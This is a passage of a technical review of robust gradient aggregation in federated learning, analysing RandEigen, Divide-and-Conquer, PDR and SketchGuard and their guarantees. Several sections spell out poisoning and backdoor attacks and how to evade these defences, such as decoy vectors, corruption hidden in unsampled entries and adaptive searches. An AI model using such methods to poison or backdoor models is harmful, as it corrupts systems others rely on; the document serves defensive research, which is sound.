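Without an attack, RandEigen did not measurably reduce accuracy on the image datasets, but it reduced accuracy on SST2 by 2.0 points. Lee and colleagues attribute this loss to the filter removing clean gradients as outliers. They do not state what limit ε the server assumed in these runs. With ε = 0, the algorithm does no filtering and returns the plain mean, so measuring its effect on honest training requires a positive ε.

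Both tables use a corrupted fraction of 20 per cent, well above the theorem's limit of 1/12. Lee and colleagues also tested smaller fractions, including 5 per cent, and their plots show that accuracy stayed high throughout training. They report similar protection up to ε = 0.33 but don't give the figures. Above ε = 0.33, either accuracy fell sharply or the attack succeeded as often as with no defence.

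The experiments do not measure the bias. A model can reach high final accuracy even if the bias is large in some steps, so the results neither confirm nor refute the theorem's bound.

### Why RandEigen catches HIDRA

HIDRA keeps the variance of each block below a fixed threshold, but RandEigen filters on the whole vector, where the small shifts in 262 blocks add up to a large one. All 20 malicious clients send the same vector, so their projections are identical and they tie for the highest score. The server always removes the highest-scoring vectors, so one round is enough to remove all 20.

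The same round also removes honest vectors. If the malicious 20 per cent of the vectors lie at a distance D from the honest mean, they move the mean of the whole list by 0.2D. The malicious vectors score 0.8D, and honest vectors that vary little along this direction score about 0.2D. The server therefore removes each honest vector with probability 0.2/0.8, or one in four, and loses about 20 of the 80. On MNIST, losing this many honest gradients evidently did little harm.

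Lee and colleagues attribute the result to two things. RandEigen does not split the vectors, and it stops when the variance converges instead of at a sharp threshold. Their tests change both at once, so they cannot show how much each contributes. A filter with an ordinary threshold, applied to whole vectors through their inner products, might also have caught HIDRA. The earlier estimate for independent entries suggests it would have, by a small margin. Testing that filter would show whether the new stopping rule adds any protection.

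### The missing adaptive test

Before RandEigen existed, Choudhary and colleagues designed HIDRA to attack deterministic filters, which it broke. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the version of HIDRA they ran overfits to those filters' thresholds. Their threat model includes attackers who know the defence, but no reported attack uses knowledge of RandEigen's stopping rule.

Robust aggregators have often failed at this point. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) designed a separate attack for each of the then state-of-the-art aggregators it studied. Each attack was optimised to get malicious clients past the step that shortens long vectors, the step that filters out suspicious clients, or both. The attacks worked in experiments on several datasets.

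Randomness makes such a search harder but doesn't prevent it. An attacker who sees the honest vectors can run RandEigen many times with its own random projections, try different distances and directions, and send the corruption that causes the most bias on average. At the reported speed, a thousand trial runs would take about 40 minutes.

RandEigen tends to keep removing honest vectors, which could strengthen an attack. Suppose the malicious vectors share a moderate shift in one direction, while the honest vectors vary more in many others. The malicious vectors score low along those other directions, so the server mostly removes honest ones. If it removes half of the 80 honest vectors and none of the 20 malicious ones, the malicious share rises from 20 to 33 per cent, and the same shift moves the average two-thirds further. An experiment on real gradients would show whether the filter detects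 the shared shift before that happens.

Some attacks might avoid large deviations. Lee and colleagues mention DRUPE, a backdoor attack that tries to make the embeddings of poisoned samples (the network's internal representations of them) statistically indistinguishable from those of clean samples. They write that a defence that limits bias would not stop an attacker who could do the same with gradients.

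The conference's artefact evaluation committee tested the paper's code. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have independently replicated the experiments, run a larger test or designed an attack specifically for RandEigen.

### Poisoned data and edited models

Lee and colleagues also ran two data-poisoning attacks on MNIST in centralised training. Gradient matching alters training examples so that their gradients push the model towards a chosen error. The subpopulation attack poisons examples from one part of the data so that the model fails on that part. Both attacks poisoned less than 5 per cent of the training data.

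| Attack | Success without defence | Success with RandEigen | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 87.0% | 4.2% | 94.0% | 93.1% |
| Subpopulation attack | 93.0% | 3.1% | 92.7% | 92.5% |

These results matter because the attacks resemble planting poisoned examples in web data, and the corrupted fraction is within the theorem's range. To explain the success, Lee and colleagues plot the gradients along the top direction, where the poisoned ones are separate from the clean ones. The plots come from the first training step, before the model has learned anything, so they don't show that poisoned gradients remain as easy to distinguish later. The tests include neither of the block-wise methods, and a simpler filter might have worked as well.

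The ninth attack, the Data Free Backdoor Attack, normally edits a model's parameters after training, so defences that run during training cannot stop it. Lee and colleagues adapted it to federated learning. In each step, the malicious clients edit the model they receive and send the difference as if it were a gradient. With 10 to 20 per cent of the clients malicious, RandEigen reduced the attack's success rate from about 94 per cent to 2.5 per cent or less and lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

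### Speed

On the image networks, using an Nvidia V100 graphics processor, RandEigen took 2.1 to 2.8 seconds per aggregation, compared with 32 to 42 seconds for the block-wise methods and less than 0.01 seconds for the plain mean. Over 100 steps, this comes to about four minutes for RandEigen and about an hour for the block-wise methods.

Lee and colleagues report that RandEigen is about 15 times faster than filtering at d = 1,000 and more than 300 times faster near d = 9,000. Here d appears to mean the block length in the filtering baseline, which the plot varies. With blocks of 1,000 entries, filtering takes 37 seconds for the full network and RandEigen takes 2.4, a ratio of about 15.

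RandEigen's expected speedup over the baseline grows with the square of the block length, so it should be 81 times as large at 9,000 entries as at 1,000. The reported speedup rises only about 20-fold, from 15 to just over 300. The baseline's time per training step also rises less than expected. It goes from about 35 seconds for blocks of 1,000 entries to 263 seconds for blocks of 5,000, a 7.5-fold increase instead of a 25-fold one. RandEigen's advantage still grows quickly, but more slowly than the quadratic rate that Lee and colleagues say they confirm.

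The choice of baseline matters more, because Lee and colleagues did not time exact filtering with inner products, which needs far fewer multiplications than RandEigen's projection when there are only 100 vectors. Their measurements show that RandEigen is much faster than covariance-based filtering, but not whether it is faster than the best exact filter for 100 clients.

### The timings for BERT

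BERT has 512 times as many parameters as the image networks, but the reported aggregation times are not longer. RandEigen took 1.6 to 1.8 seconds on BERT, and the block-wise methods took 35 to 38 seconds. Three of the six baseline times for BERT match the corresponding MNIST times to the hundredth of a second: 37.68 seconds for filtering without an attack, 37.47 seconds for filtering under the HIDRA attack, and 36.43 seconds for no-regret under HIDRA.

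If the server aggregated all 2²⁷ parameters, RandEigen's projection would need about 150 times as many multiplications for 20 clients as it does for 100 clients with the smaller network. The baselines would have to process about 134,000 blocks instead of 262. With fewer clients, the maximum number of filtering rounds falls from 40 to eight, but their filtering should still take around 100 times as long, or about an hour per step.

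The server may have aggregated only a small part of BERT's parameters, or some timings may have been copied from one table to the other by mistake. Lee and colleagues give BERT's total size but not the length of the clients' vectors. The released code should show which explanation is correct. If the vectors were much shorter than 2²⁷ entries, the accuracy figures would still be evidence that RandEigen can protect language-model fine-tuning, but the small image network would be the largest test of its scaling.

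### Memory for individual gradients

Lee and colleagues report that RandEigen needs at most 0.05 GB of extra graphics memory, compared with 0.03 GB for the block-wise methods. The 0.05 GB covers the working space for the short vectors. It cannot include the 100 gradients or a complete projection matrix, since either alone takes up more than 0.05 GB even for the image networks.

Storing the gradients becomes the main problem as models grow. A hundred gradients with 2³⁰ single-precision entries each take 400 GiB, which is 25 times the memory of the graphics processor in these tests and more than the machine's 256 GB of main memory. Any filter that assesses vectors separately has this problem. In federated learning, the server receives separate vectors anyway and can keep them on disk. Centralised training normally avoids storing them, because the program adds up each batch's gradients as it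 computes them and needs space for only one sum.

Averaging small groups of examples before filtering saves memory, but five poisoned examples among 100 could then corrupt five of ten groups, which is too many for any aggregator to tolerate.

A server that holds the data can instead process the batch twice. In the first pass, it computes each example's gradient and keeps only the short projected version. For 100 gradients of 2³⁰ entries, the projected versions take up less than 1 MB. In the second pass, after filtering, the server computes an ordinary batch gradient from the examples that remain. This roughly doubles the gradient computation, and the server still has to generate the projection matrix in pieces.

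Exact filtering can do without the projection. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for example i is the product eᵢaᵢᵀ, where aᵢ is the layer's input and eᵢ is the error signal that the training program passes back to the layer. The inner product of two such gradients is therefore

(eᵢ · eⱼ)(aᵢ · aⱼ).

The server can compute this from the short vectors aᵢ and eᵢ without forming the gradients. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, it handles 20,000 numbers per example instead of 100 million. Adding the results over all layers gives the exact 100 × 100 matrix that the filter needs, and a second pass over the surviving examples gives their average gradient. Convolutional layers and transformers like BERT apply the same weights at many positions, so the server must sum over pairs of positions, which takes more computation for long inputs. In federated learning, the server cannot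 use this method because it doesn't see the clients' data.

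## Other randomised shortcuts: sampled coordinates and sketched distances

RandEigen shortens each gradient by mixing all its entries. Divide-and-Conquer, an older method, takes a random sample of the entries and looks for the top direction in that sample. Other methods project the gradients as RandEigen does, but use the short versions only to measure how far apart the gradients are. Both of these other shortcuts take little computation or communication, but neither has a proven bias bound independent of dimension.

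### Sampling coordinates

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), designed Divide-and-Conquer after their own attacks had defeated the aggregators then in use for federated learning. They put the cost of a spectral search on full gradients at d³, so their server searches a sample instead. It assumes that m clients are malicious and repeats these steps for a chosen number of rounds:

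1. Pick q coordinates at random and keep only those entries of each vector.
2. Subtract the mean and find the top direction of the shortened vectors.
3. Score each vector by its squared position along that direction.
4. Mark the cm vectors with the highest scores, where c is a constant that the server chooses.

Each round starts again from all n vectors with a new sample. After the last round, the server averages the full-length vectors that it never marked. The main tests used q = 10,000, c = 1 and only one round, so they don't measure whether repetition helps.

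If the server uses inner products, the search takes n²q multiplications per round, or 2.5 × 10⁷ for 50 clients. The final average takes another nd operations. Exact inner products of 50 whole gradients with a million entries each would take 2.5 × 10⁹ multiplications. That is a hundred times as many as the sampled search, but it would still take less than half a second at the speed assumed earlier, so sampling saves little time for batches of this size.

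### A guarantee for one distant cluster

The guarantee assumes that the honest and malicious vectors are drawn from two distributions, each with variance at most σ² in every direction. If the two means are at least √(6/ε)·σ apart, the top direction separates the groups, meaning that for some cut-off, less than a fraction ε of the honest vectors score above it and less than a fraction ε of the malicious ones score below it.

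A malicious cluster closer than that may survive, but it can shift the mean only by order √ε·σ. Divide-and-Conquer would therefore reach the optimal order if attackers always behaved like this. The printed proof drops a factor of 1 − 2ε. With the factor restored, the proof supports its constant of 6 only up to ε = 0.05, and needs about 12 at ε = 0.2.

Removing exactly m vectors is also not enough. With 40 honest and ten malicious clients, up to about eight honest vectors may lie above the cut-off. If those eight score highest, the server removes them and only two malicious vectors. Setting c to 2 would fix this, but the server would then remove at least ten honest vectors every time.

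The lemma concerns the top direction of whole vectors, but the server computes that direction from sampled entries only. If the attacker spreads the shift evenly over the gradient, sampling makes little difference in a small batch. With 50 vectors of a million independent entries, sampling 10,000 entries reduces the squared shift 100-fold and the honest top variance about 88-fold, so the attack stands out almost as clearly as before. With 10,000 vectors, the honest top variance falls only 30-fold, and the attacker can shift the vectors about 1.8 times as far without standing out more than they would without sampling.

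In experiments with 20 per cent malicious clients, Divide-and-Conquer lost much less accuracy than earlier defences. Against attackers who knew every honest gradient, it lost at most 6.1 percentage points on CIFAR10 with the AlexNet network and 6.3 points with VGG11. Under the strongest attacks, the best of the earlier defences lost 36.8 and 32.5 points respectively.

The worst losses for Divide-and-Conquer came from an attack that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed against it. The attack adds the same perturbation to the honest average for every malicious client and searches only for its best size. The malicious vectors are therefore identical, which is the case the lemma covers. The test gives little evidence of how the defence handles attackers who use several directions.

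The defence also depends on the honest clients having similar data. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters that differ from client to client, the honest gradients do not point in a common direction. An attacker who knew the honest gradients reduced accuracy from 86.6 to 7.3 per cent. The strongest attack without that knowledge reduced it to 73.9 per cent, compared with 66.4 per cent for Krum, the best of the older rules in that test.

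### Two ways past Divide-and-Conquer

Zuo and colleagues point out that an attacker can hide the corruption in entries that the server doesn't sample. Suppose the malicious clients send gradients that look honest except for one huge entry. If the server samples 10,000 of a million entries, it misses the huge one 99 per cent of the time and then includes it in full in the final average. Ten rounds of sampling would raise the chance of catching it in a given training step only to about 10 per cent. A random projection doesn't have this weakness, because it spreads every entry over the whole short vector.

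Choudhary and colleagues describe an attack on Divide-and-Conquer that works on any sample. When reviewers asked why the HIDRA paper did not test Divide-and-Conquer, they replied in an appendix that it is not a strong aggregator. Unlike an ordinary filter, it never computes a new top direction after removing vectors, so it misses corruption along any other direction.

The attacker picks a random vector of zeros and ones, and a second vector with the zeros and ones swapped. The two are perpendicular on any subset of the coordinates, so the attacker doesn't need to know which ones the defence samples. One malicious client sends a decoy far out along the first vector. The others send vectors along the second, at 2 per cent of that distance. The decoy determines the top direction, and the other malicious vectors score low.

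Choudhary and colleagues tested this attack at a single training step, with ε = 0.2 and 1,000 gradient entries from a CIFAR10 network. The server marked none of the vectors along the second direction, and the bias grew with the decoy's distance. The published materials for Divide-and-Conquer did not include the algorithm, so Choudhary and colleagues wrote their own version and checked it with one of the algorithm's designers. They did not train a model under this attack.

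They also write that the bias can grow without limit. This is doubtful with a single decoy, because the decoy and the group together tilt the top direction slightly, so at a large enough distance the group would score above the honest vectors. Two decoys on opposite sides of the mean avoid the tilt. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious. Two of them send decoys at distances +D and −D, and the other 18 send vectors at D/5 along the second direction. The server removes the two decoys and 18 honest vectors. The 18 malicious vectors among the remaining 80 shift the average by 18/80 × D/5, or 0.045D, which is 45σ when D = 1,000σ.

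More rounds don't help, because each one starts from the full list and finds the same decoys. The server would have to remove the marked vectors and search again, as an ordinary filter does. Rejecting vectors of unusual length would only limit the damage from both attacks.

### Rules that use only distances

Several older aggregators never look for a direction of high variance. They need only the distances between vectors:

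- Krum returns the single vector with the smallest total squared distance to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours.
- Multi-Krum repeats this choice and averages the selected vectors.
- The geometric median usually comes from the Weiszfeld algorithm, which repeatedly takes a weighted average, with each vector's weight inversely proportional to its distance from the current estimate.
- Clustering rules group nearby vectors and typically average the largest group.

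Since a random projection nearly preserves distances, the server can run such a rule on short vectors. Zuo and colleagues turned this into a general framework, Projected Dimensionality Reduction (PDR). The server projects the gradients, and the rule assigns each short vector a nonnegative weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The server then applies these weights to the full gradients. For Krum, one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

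The framework covers rules that give each client a single weight based on distances. Zuo and colleagues name Krum, the geometric median and Bulyan, and clustering rules that weight clients this way also qualify. They exclude the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean because a projection mixes the entries that these two rules process separately.

As Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe it, Bulyan selects vectors in the same way as Multi-Krum, then takes a trimmed mean of each entry. A single weight per client cannot represent that last step, so Bulyan belongs on the list only with a change.

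### What the sketch passes on

The proof starts from a guarantee for the original rule. Let ν² be the largest expected squared distance between two honest vectors. The rule must keep its expected squared bias below Cεν² for some constant C. The projection changes this bound in two places:

1. The distances between honest vectors may grow, so ν² in the short space can be up to 1 + η times as large, where η is the distortion of the projection.
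2. The error may look smaller after projection than it is. The output and the honest mean are both weighted sums of the received vectors, so their difference lies in the space that those vectors span, where the projection shrinks squared lengths by a factor of 1 − η at most.

The squared bias is therefore at most

Cεν² · (1 + η)/(1 − η).

The projected rule can choose different vectors from the original rule, because the proof only requires the original guarantee to hold for the short vectors.

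A sketch can thus preserve a guarantee in slightly weakened form, but cannot improve it. The rules covered here remain weak aggregators because squared distances between honest vectors reflect their total variance, which in a batch of n vectors can be up to n − 1 times the top variance. For Krum, the constant C also has to grow like 1/ε. Krum returns one client's vector even when nobody attacks, so its error doesn't vanish as ε goes to zero.

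The projection has to be a subspace embedding in each of the T training steps. For a total failure probability δ, the earlier condition on k becomes

k ≥ (18/η²) · (n + 2·ln(2T/δ)).

Zuo and colleagues used 50 clients, 100 steps and k = 4,096. With δ = 0.01, η is 0.55, which multiplies the bound on the squared bias by about 3.5 and the bound on the bias by about 1.9. Lowering the factor for the squared bias to 1.2 would take about 152,000 dimensions. At k = 1,024, which they also tested, the theorem gives no guarantee.

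The theorems for whole training runs use two further limits. Let v² bound the variance of a client's gradient due to sampling its own data, and let h² bound the squared distance between a client's expected gradient and the global one. For general smooth loss functions, the average squared length of the gradient falls at the rate 1/√T towards a floor of

4Cε · (1 + η)/(1 − η) · (v² + 2h²) + 2(v² + h²).

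For strongly convex functions, which curve upwards at a rate of at least μ, the squared distance to the best parameters falls at the rate 1/T towards a floor of 8/μ² times the same expression. Only the first term of the floor depends on the attack and the projection. The second term remains even with no attackers, because the proof doesn't use the fact that averaging over clients reduces sampling noise.

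### Speed and accuracy in the tests

Zuo and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet, with data that differed between clients. They tested four attacks, with 10 or 30 per cent of the clients corrupted. The aggregation rules included Krum, Bulyan, the geometric median and maximum correntropy aggregation (MCA), which gives less weight to distant vectors. The table compares each rule with its projected version wherever training converged.

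| Rule | Speed-up of aggregation | Change in best accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 37 to 121 times | −5.9 to +10.2 |
| Bulyan | 35 to 89 times | −7.3 to +4.0 |
| Geometric median | 4 to 16 times | −4.1 to +5.4 |
| MCA | 1.4 to 9 times | −1.7 to +6.1 |

The abstract's description of the speedup as "orders of magnitude" is accurate for Krum and Bulyan but not for the other two. On CIFAR10, Krum's aggregation time fell from about 8 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

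The number of operations doesn't explain these gains, which probably come from replacing a slow comparison of pairs with one large matrix multiplication. At the default settings, one in eight entries of the projection matrix is non-zero, so each gradient entry contributes to about 512 of the 4,096 entries in the projected gradient. The projection therefore takes about 512·nd operations, not the order nd that the paper claims. In a test, reducing the 512 to 32 barely changed projected Krum's running time. Exact inner products for 50 clients take 50·nd operations, and each of these rules can compute all the distances it needs from them. They could also be computed with one large matrix multiplication.

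The sparse matrix also weakens the guarantee for unusual vectors. If a gradient has a single non-zero entry, the variance of its projected squared length is 3.5 times as large as with a Gaussian matrix. An attacker can send such a vector, and the constant 18 in the formula for k does not account for it.

The accuracy figures vary too much to show small effects. When Zuo and colleagues changed the projection settings under one attack, accuracy varied between 66 and 74 per cent with no clear pattern. In one setting, projected Krum beat ordinary Krum by ten points. Chance is a more likely explanation for this than their suggestion that projection can filter out adversarial noise.

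Bulyan is the exception, as its projected version was 2.4 to 7.3 points worse under three of the four attacks on CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet with 30 per cent of clients malicious. The missing trimming step may be the reason. Bulyan's guarantee also did not cover these tests, because it requires at least 4m + 3 clients when m are malicious. With 15 malicious clients, that means 63, and the tests had 50.

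The failures match the theory closely. Training failed to converge in 11 of 128 settings with the original rule, and in the same 11 with the projected version. On CIFAR100, Krum reached no more than 35 per cent accuracy, whether or not the attack did much damage to other rules, while the geometric median often reached 58 per cent. Krum was at a similar disadvantage with projection. None of the four attacks targeted the projection.

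### Sketches sent over the network

A sketch can also save communication. Decentralised federated learning has no server, and each client averages its model with its neighbours' models. Common defences accept a neighbour's model only if it lies within a certain distance of the client's own. To measure that distance, the client first has to download the whole model. Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues (2025), in *Screen Before You Fetch*, calculate that a client with 299 neighbours and a model of 60 million parameters receives 72 GB per round before it rejects any model.

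In the SketchGuard protocol, a client's neighbours first send it short summaries of their models, called count sketches. A count sketch assigns each parameter at random to one of a few buckets, gives it a random sign and adds up each bucket. This takes only order d operations and needs no stored matrix. The distance between two sketches approximates the distance between the models. The client then downloads only the models whose sketches are close to its own.

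As with RandEigen's projection, an attacker who knows the random assignment can build a harmful model with a harmless sketch. Rangwala and colleagues prove that every public linear sketch leaves the client with two bad options. If it trusts the sketches, the attacker can poison its model. If it checks every downloaded model, it stays safe but has to download all the malicious ones, which cancels the saving. Keeping the assignment secret for a while is not enough either, since a malicious neighbour can simply report a false sketch. SketchGuard therefore adds three rules:

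- Every client commits to its model, by publishing a hash of it, before the protocol draws the random assignment for that round.
- The client checks the exact distance of every model it downloads.
- The client bans any neighbour whose model doesn't match its sketch.

Because of the exact check, the sketch size doesn't appear in the convergence bounds. In tests on three image datasets with two distance filters, the test error stayed within 0.003 of the uncompressed filter's. Under attack, SketchGuard transferred 70 per cent as many bytes as a full exchange, and on emulated network links a round took 61 per cent as long as one with BALANCE, the leading filter of this kind.

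Even when SketchGuard rejects every malicious model, it saves less than half of the traffic, because a client still downloads the honest models and the protocol assumes that honest neighbours are in the majority. Like the filter it speeds up, SketchGuard accepts any harmful model within the permitted distance.

*Beyond Trade-offs* (2025) applies projection in a system with a server. The clients project their updates and add noise to protect their data, and the server aggregates the short vectors with a robust rule before expanding the result to full length. The paper proves that projection preserves the rule's guarantee under a standard criterion called robust averaging. Unlike in PDR, the server never receives the full gradients, so it must reconstruct d entries from k numbers.

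### The methods compared

The table compares these methods with RandEigen and the entropy scores of Dong and colleagues, both of which are used to search for directions of high variance across the whole gradient.

| Method | Randomised step | Cost | Guarantee | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr) | Samples q entries | n²q per round, plus nd | Separates one distant malicious cluster; proven for whole vectors only | Decoys, unsampled entries, clients with differing data |
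| PDR (Zuo and colleagues) | Sparse projection to k dimensions | About 512·nd at the default settings, plus the rule on short vectors | Squared-bias bound of the original rule times (1 + η)/(1 − η) | Bound still depends on total variance |
| SketchGuard (Rangwala and colleagues) | Count sketch with a new random assignment each round | Order k numbers per neighbour, plus d per accepted neighbour | Convergence with a distance filter | Accepts harmful models within the permitted distance |
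| Projected updates with privacy noise (*Beyond Trade-offs*) | Clients project their updates | Each client sends a compressed update | Preserves the rule's robust-averaging guarantee | Server must reconstruct the full update |
| RandEigen (Lee and colleagues) | Gaussian projection and random removal | Õ(nd) | Claimed bias of Õ(1)·σ for ε up to 1/12 | Gaps in the proof; no attack designed against it |
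| Entropy scores (Dong and colleagues) | Random sketch of the scores | Õ(nd) | Bias of order √ε·σ | Large constants; needs a bound on the clean variance |

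## What a bias bound buys during training

Gradient descent with a biased gradient keeps improving the model until the honest gradient is about as small as the bias at each step. After that, the attacker can cancel any further progress. The quality of the final model therefore depends on the absolute size of the bias, not only on its ratio to σ.

### From one step to a whole run

Let f be the average loss over the honest data, and suppose that its gradient ∇f changes by at most L times the distance the parameters move. In each step, the server moves the parameters against ∇f + e, where the error e has length at most b. With a learning rate of 1/L, the new loss satisfies

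f(w_new) ≤ f(w) − (‖∇f(w)‖² − ‖e‖²)/(2L).

The loss falls whenever the honest gradient is longer than the error. The total fall over T steps cannot exceed the gap between the starting loss f(w₀) and the minimum f*, so

average of ‖∇f‖² ≤ 2L·(f(w₀) − f*)/T + b².

Longer training shrinks the term containing T but leaves b² as a floor. An attacker can reach this floor by adding the same error e at every step, because training then settles where ∇f = −e.

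*On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (2020) similarly proves that SGD gets within a neighbourhood of order b² after a finite number of steps. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove a bound of the same form, with the term in T twice as large and the floor four times as large. Their bound covers the model at which the aggregated gradient was shortest, which the server can identify.

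Suppose L = 10, the starting loss is 2 above the minimum, and σ = 0.3. The ordinary filter with a threshold of 9σ² and ε = 0.1 limits the bias to 1.33σ, or about 0.4. The table gives the resulting limit on the root-mean-square length of the honest gradient, and the limits with no bias and with ten times the bias.

| Steps | No bias | Bias 0.4 | Bias 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 4.05 |
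| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 4.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 4.00 |

With these numbers, the gradient at the start of training has length at most √(2 × 10 × 2), or about 6.3. An untrained model therefore already satisfies any guarantee that a bias bound above 6.3 provides. RandEigen's printed bound for ε = 0.05 is 56 here.

A small gradient doesn't ensure a low loss, because the loss may be nearly flat far from its minimum. If ‖∇f‖² is always at least 2μ times the excess loss (the loss minus its minimum) for some constant μ > 0, the excess loss settles at no more than b²/(2μ). For b = 0.4, that is 0.08 when μ = 1 and 0.8 when μ = 0.1. Zhao, Yu and Wan (2024), in *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, prove that for strongly convex losses, the parameters end up within 2b/μ of the best ones, but neural networks have no such guarantee.

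### Noise cancels, bias accumulates

Even without an attacker, the average gradient of a batch differs from the gradient over the full dataset by a random error. These errors partly cancel, so their sum over T steps grows like √T, while a bias that always points the same way adds up in proportion to T. If the bias is a tenth the size of the random error in a single step, the accumulated bias overtakes the accumulated random error after 100 steps.

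The noise also lets the attacker introduce more bias, because the bound on the bias grows with the scatter of the honest vectors. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) separates this scatter into random sampling within each client, with variance s², and differences between clients, with variance G². Both are total variances, summed over all entries. If the squared bias of an aggregator is at most κ times the total variance, the floor is of order κ(s² + G²).

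Momentum removes the s² part. Each client sends a running average of its recent gradients instead of the latest one. This reduces the client's sampling noise, which makes poisoned gradients harder to disguise as noise. Momentum cannot average away differences between clients, because they persist from step to step.

Ruan and colleagues also prove that no analysis could lower either floor for all rules with a given κ. They construct an aggregator that errs in the same direction at every step, as far as κ allows, so that the server in effect minimises a skewed loss. In their tests, where four of 17 clients were malicious, momentum reduced the damage for Krum, the trimmed mean, the median and the geometric median, but a gap to training on the honest clients alone remained.

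### Two meanings of "optimal"

Robust statistics measures bias against the largest variance in any one direction, ‖Σ‖₂. Much of the literature on Byzantine learning instead uses the total variance, tr(Σ), as in the coefficient κ above. Papers in both traditions describe aggregators as "optimal", but the word has a different meaning in each.

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah et al.) proves that when κ is defined relative to total variance and f of n vectors are corrupt, no rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f). For n = 100 and f = 10, this limit is 0.125. Ignoring constant factors, κ is 0.14 for the trimmed mean, 1.1 for Krum, and 1.3 for the median and geometric median. For the last three rules, κ stays above 1 however few vectors are corrupt.

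The same paper improves all three rules with nearest neighbour mixing (NNM). Before aggregation, the server replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, including itself. This shrinks the variance of the honest vectors by a factor of order f/n and brings the three rules to the optimal order.

*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) proposes smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA), in which the server averages the n − f vectors whose covariance matrix has the smallest top eigenvalue. SMEA needs no variance bound as input, and its squared bias is of order (f/n)·‖Σ‖₂, where ‖Σ‖₂ is the largest variance in any single direction. But for n = 100 and f = 10, the server has about 1.7 × 10¹³ subsets to check. CAF, the later filter that also needs no variance bound, achieves the same order of squared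 bias in polynomial time.

| Aggregator | Optimal order for total variance? | Optimal order for top variance? |
|---|---|---|
| Krum, median, geometric median | No | No |
| The same rules after NNM | Yes | Not proven |
| Trimmed mean | Yes, for ε well below one half | No |
| Filtering with a variance bound, CAF, entropy scores | Yes | Yes |
| SMEA | Yes, in exponential time | Yes, in exponential time |
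| RandEigen, as claimed | No, the bound does not shrink with ε | No, for the same reason |

An aggregator that is optimal for the top variance is also optimal for the total variance, since ‖Σ‖₂ never exceeds tr(Σ). The converse fails because the total can be much larger than the top variance, so the trimmed mean can be optimal by one paper's measure and weak by another's.

The choice between CAF and the trimmed mean matters when the honest vectors scatter in many directions, for instance because clients add random noise to every entry to protect their data. Allouah and colleagues calculate that replacing CAF with the trimmed mean in that setting increases the terms in the error bound that depend on the attackers by a factor of d.

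A convergence theorem can hide this advantage. *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning Using 1-Center and 1-Mean Clustering* (Yi, You and colleagues, 2023) presents both criteria and gives a floor proportional to G² for each. Because G² is a total variance, the floor does not reflect a rule's stronger guarantee. The advantage appears only when the theorem also measures differences between clients along single directions.

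### What "independent of dimension" hides

σ itself can grow with d when there are fewer gradients than entries in each, as in the earlier example of a million independent entries. The top variance of n gradients with d independent entries of variance 1 is about (1 + √(d/n))², which is close to d/n when d is much larger than n. The table shows the effect for 100 gradients and ε = 0.1, with all constants in the bounds set to 1.

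| Entries d | σ | Strong bound, √ε·σ | Weak bound, √(εd) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 3.5 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 101 | 32 | 316 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,001 | 317 | 3,162 |

Both bounds grow like √d for large d, but the strong one is smaller by a factor of √n, which is 10 here. The floor on the squared gradient is therefore about 100 times lower, though it still grows in proportion to d.

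Real gradients don't necessarily behave this way. If the total variance V stays the same as models grow, σ² lies between V/(n − 1) and V for any d, and the permitted bias doesn't necessarily grow. So whether a strong aggregator protects a large model depends on how V changes with model size and how the variance is spread across directions.

Some of the error grows with the dimension d even without an attacker. Yin and colleagues prove that for Gaussian data, any method that estimates a mean from N samples in total has an error of at least order √(d/N) with constant probability. The bias bounds for a fixed batch don't include this error.

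### Trusted data for the uncertain directions

A server with its own small clean dataset can compute a trusted gradient. If the dataset has N₀ examples and the gradient of one example has variance τ² in every direction, the squared error of the trusted gradient is τ²d/N₀. For 100 examples and d = 2¹⁸, the squared error is about 2,600τ², so the gradient is too noisy to train on.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, use the trusted gradient only where the clients' gradients are unreliable:

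1. Find the p directions in which the received vectors vary most.
2. If the variance along the p-th direction exceeds a threshold, remove vectors that lie far out in these p directions, and repeat.
3. Otherwise, take the components along these p directions from the trusted gradient and all other components from the mean of the remaining vectors.

The trusted data now need to supply only p numbers, one for each direction. The theorem requires p to exceed 8/α, where α is the fraction of clients that are honest. For α = 0.9, nine directions are enough, and 100 trusted examples contribute at most 0.27τ² to the bound on the squared error. The method works even when most clients are malicious, which is impossible for any aggregator without outside information. It requires that the attacker not know the trusted data.

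The error bound still depends on the number of clients, n, because it is proportional to the filter's threshold, which contains the factor 1 + 2d/(αn). For 100 clients, α = 0.9 and d = 2¹⁸, this factor is about 5,800. Liu and colleagues remove the dependence on d only when the number of clients is at least of order d/α, or about 290,000 here. Trusted data therefore correct the directions where an attack is most visible, but the scatter of a small batch still grows with the model's size.

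Ruan and colleagues leave methods that need clean data out of their analysis because servers often have none. Lee and colleagues raise the same objection to estimating a variance threshold in advance.

### When honest clients disagree

Suppose only one of ten hospitals treats patients with a rare disease. Its gradient differs from the others because only its data include that disease. A malicious client could send the same vector. If the server discards the vector, the model may never learn to recognise the disease, but keeping it may let the model learn whatever the attacker chose.

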